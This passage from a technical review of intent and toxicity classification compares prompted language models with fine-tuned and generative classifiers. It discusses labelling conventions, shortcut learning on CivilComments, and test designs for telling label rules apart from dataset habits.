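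Šuppa and Kopčan tested whether missing conventions cause the errors by adding those conventions to the questions. They had already used a language model and 500 labelled examples per task to search for better questions, and some of the improved questions stated conventions, in 65 sentences altogether. Adding only these sentences to the original questions raised scores by an average of 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). The complete improved questions, some of which also showed Jev labelled examples, added 14.4 points.

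The opposite test gave weaker evidence. Deleting the sentences from the improved questions lowered scores by 1.3 points. This drop was not statistically significant, and it did not differ significantly from the effect of deleting the same amount of other text. The results also varied between datasets. On tweets labelled by the writer's stance, adding the sentences raised scores by more than 9 points in two of three versions. On the hateful posts in the example above, scores rose by 2.5 points in one version and fell by 0.8 in the other.

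This is evidence that conventions are one cause of the shortfalls, but not that they are the main cause of all 18. The test was somewhat biased towards this explanation, because most of the tasks had been chosen for large gaps that seemed to come from conventions. But the 2.5 points may understate the effect of conventions, since some may be hard to put into a sentence and easy to learn from examples. The experiment did not include CLINC150 or BANKING77, so it provides no direct evidence about intents.

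The 500 labelled examples per task (plus more for choosing between versions) also allowed a comparison of ways to learn from labels, on 13 tasks where Jev had fallen short:

| Method | Median share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Adjusting Jev's probabilities | 23% |
| Adjusting them and improving the questions | 72% |
| Fine-tuning an encoder such as RoBERTa | 59% |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 97% |

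For most of these tasks, the adjustment in the first row only makes some labels more likely overall and others less likely. It can correct for how often the annotators used each label, but it can't improve Jev's understanding of a particular text. Part of a trained classifier's advantage may therefore come from having learned the mix of labels in its dataset, and that mix could be different in messages from real users.

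### Learning to predict the text instead of the label

The classifiers described so far learn *p*(label | text). In their work on shortcuts, Li and colleagues compared them with *generative classifiers*, which learn *p*(text | label), the probability that a text with a given label would contain exactly these words in this order. They trained a language model on comments that each began with a special marker for the label. To classify a new comment, the program tries each label in turn and chooses the one with the highest value of

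log *p*(label) + Σ_*i* log *p*(word *i* | earlier words, label)

Once a shortcut fits most of the training examples, an ordinary classifier has little left to learn, but a generative classifier still has to predict every word, so a single cue is never enough. In measurements on CivilComments, the training signal from common kinds of comment soon faded for the ordinary classifier but not for the generative one.

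The results on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, were:

| Classifier | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy on its worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary encoder, equal numbers of each label in training | 90.1% | 58.1% |
| Ordinary classifier, same design as the generative one | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Generative | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The third row is the fairest comparison, because the two models had the same architecture and number of parameters. The generative classifier scored 25.7 points higher on its worst group but 11.6 points lower in-distribution, so anyone choosing by in-distribution score would have rejected it. The first and third ordinary classifiers scored within a point of each other in-distribution but almost 18 points apart on their worst groups.

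Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what users write. If the worst group is the same for both classifiers and the in-distribution figures apply to all other comments, the worst group would have to make up more than roughly 31% of comments for the generative classifier to make fewer errors than its ordinary counterpart. The threshold would be 57% against the ordinary encoder in the first row. Training with equal numbers of each label eliminated more than half of the generative classifier's 8.1-point lead over that encoder and lowered the in-distribution figure by only half a point.

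Li and colleagues trained all these models from scratch, so the results may not hold for pretrained ones. The groups also come from a single dataset, so this tests uneven performance within one source. The generative approach is not always more robust. In a simplified setting with artificial data, it almost ignored the shortcut when the real feature was reliable, but when that feature became noisier, it did worse than logistic regression both on average and on the hard cases. Using it for intent classification would also take more computation, since CLINC150's 150 intents would require scoring every message 150 times.

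### Label rules or habits of one dataset

When a trained classifier outperforms an untrained decision model, training may have taught it the rules of the task, such as which of two similar banking intents covers a failed transfer. Its lead may instead come from patterns specific to one dataset, such as the words a small group of paid writers preferred.

There is some evidence for each explanation. On BANKING77, Li and Wagle measured 86.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, given only a prompt, about 9 points below the best fine-tuned system. GPT-5.6 Sol probably understands banking queries at least as well as that system, so the fine-tuned system may have scored higher because it learned the boundaries between overlapping intents in training. The taboo-word experiment supports the second explanation, because BERT lost about 15 points on paraphrases whose meaning people had checked. Both processes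 can easily happen in the same classifier.

Most existing tests can't separate them. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the trained classifier's lead over an untrained model:

| Test messages | Labelled by | If training taught the rules | If training taught habits of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original source | Original rules | Large lead | Large lead |
| New source | New source's rules | Smaller lead | Smaller lead |
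| New source | Original rules | Large lead | Smaller lead |

Šuppa and Kopčan's comparisons belong in the first row. Transfer between existing datasets, as in BOSS, usually belongs in the second, because each dataset has its own labels. Only the comparison in the third row distinguishes between the explanations. It requires new messages, annotators who follow the original guidelines, and both kinds of classifier tested on the same items. The untrained model acts as a control, because if both classifiers' scores drop equally, the new messages are probably harder.

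Such a test needn't be large. It could use the 420 in-scope messages from new sources in CLINC14-COV, which would only need relabelling by CLINC150's rules. If exactly one of the two classifiers were right on 20% of them, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy would be about 4 points, small enough to tell whether a lead of roughly 10 points, like the one on CLINC150, remained or disappeared.

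A second measurement would test whether the decision models make errors because they lack the dataset's labelling conventions. One group of people would label messages knowing only the intent names, and another would also see the annotation guidelines and some labelled examples. If the first group made many of the same errors as the models and the second did not, the missing information would be in the conventions. If both groups agreed with the dataset's labels equally well, the names would be clear enough, and the trained classifier's lead would need another explanation.
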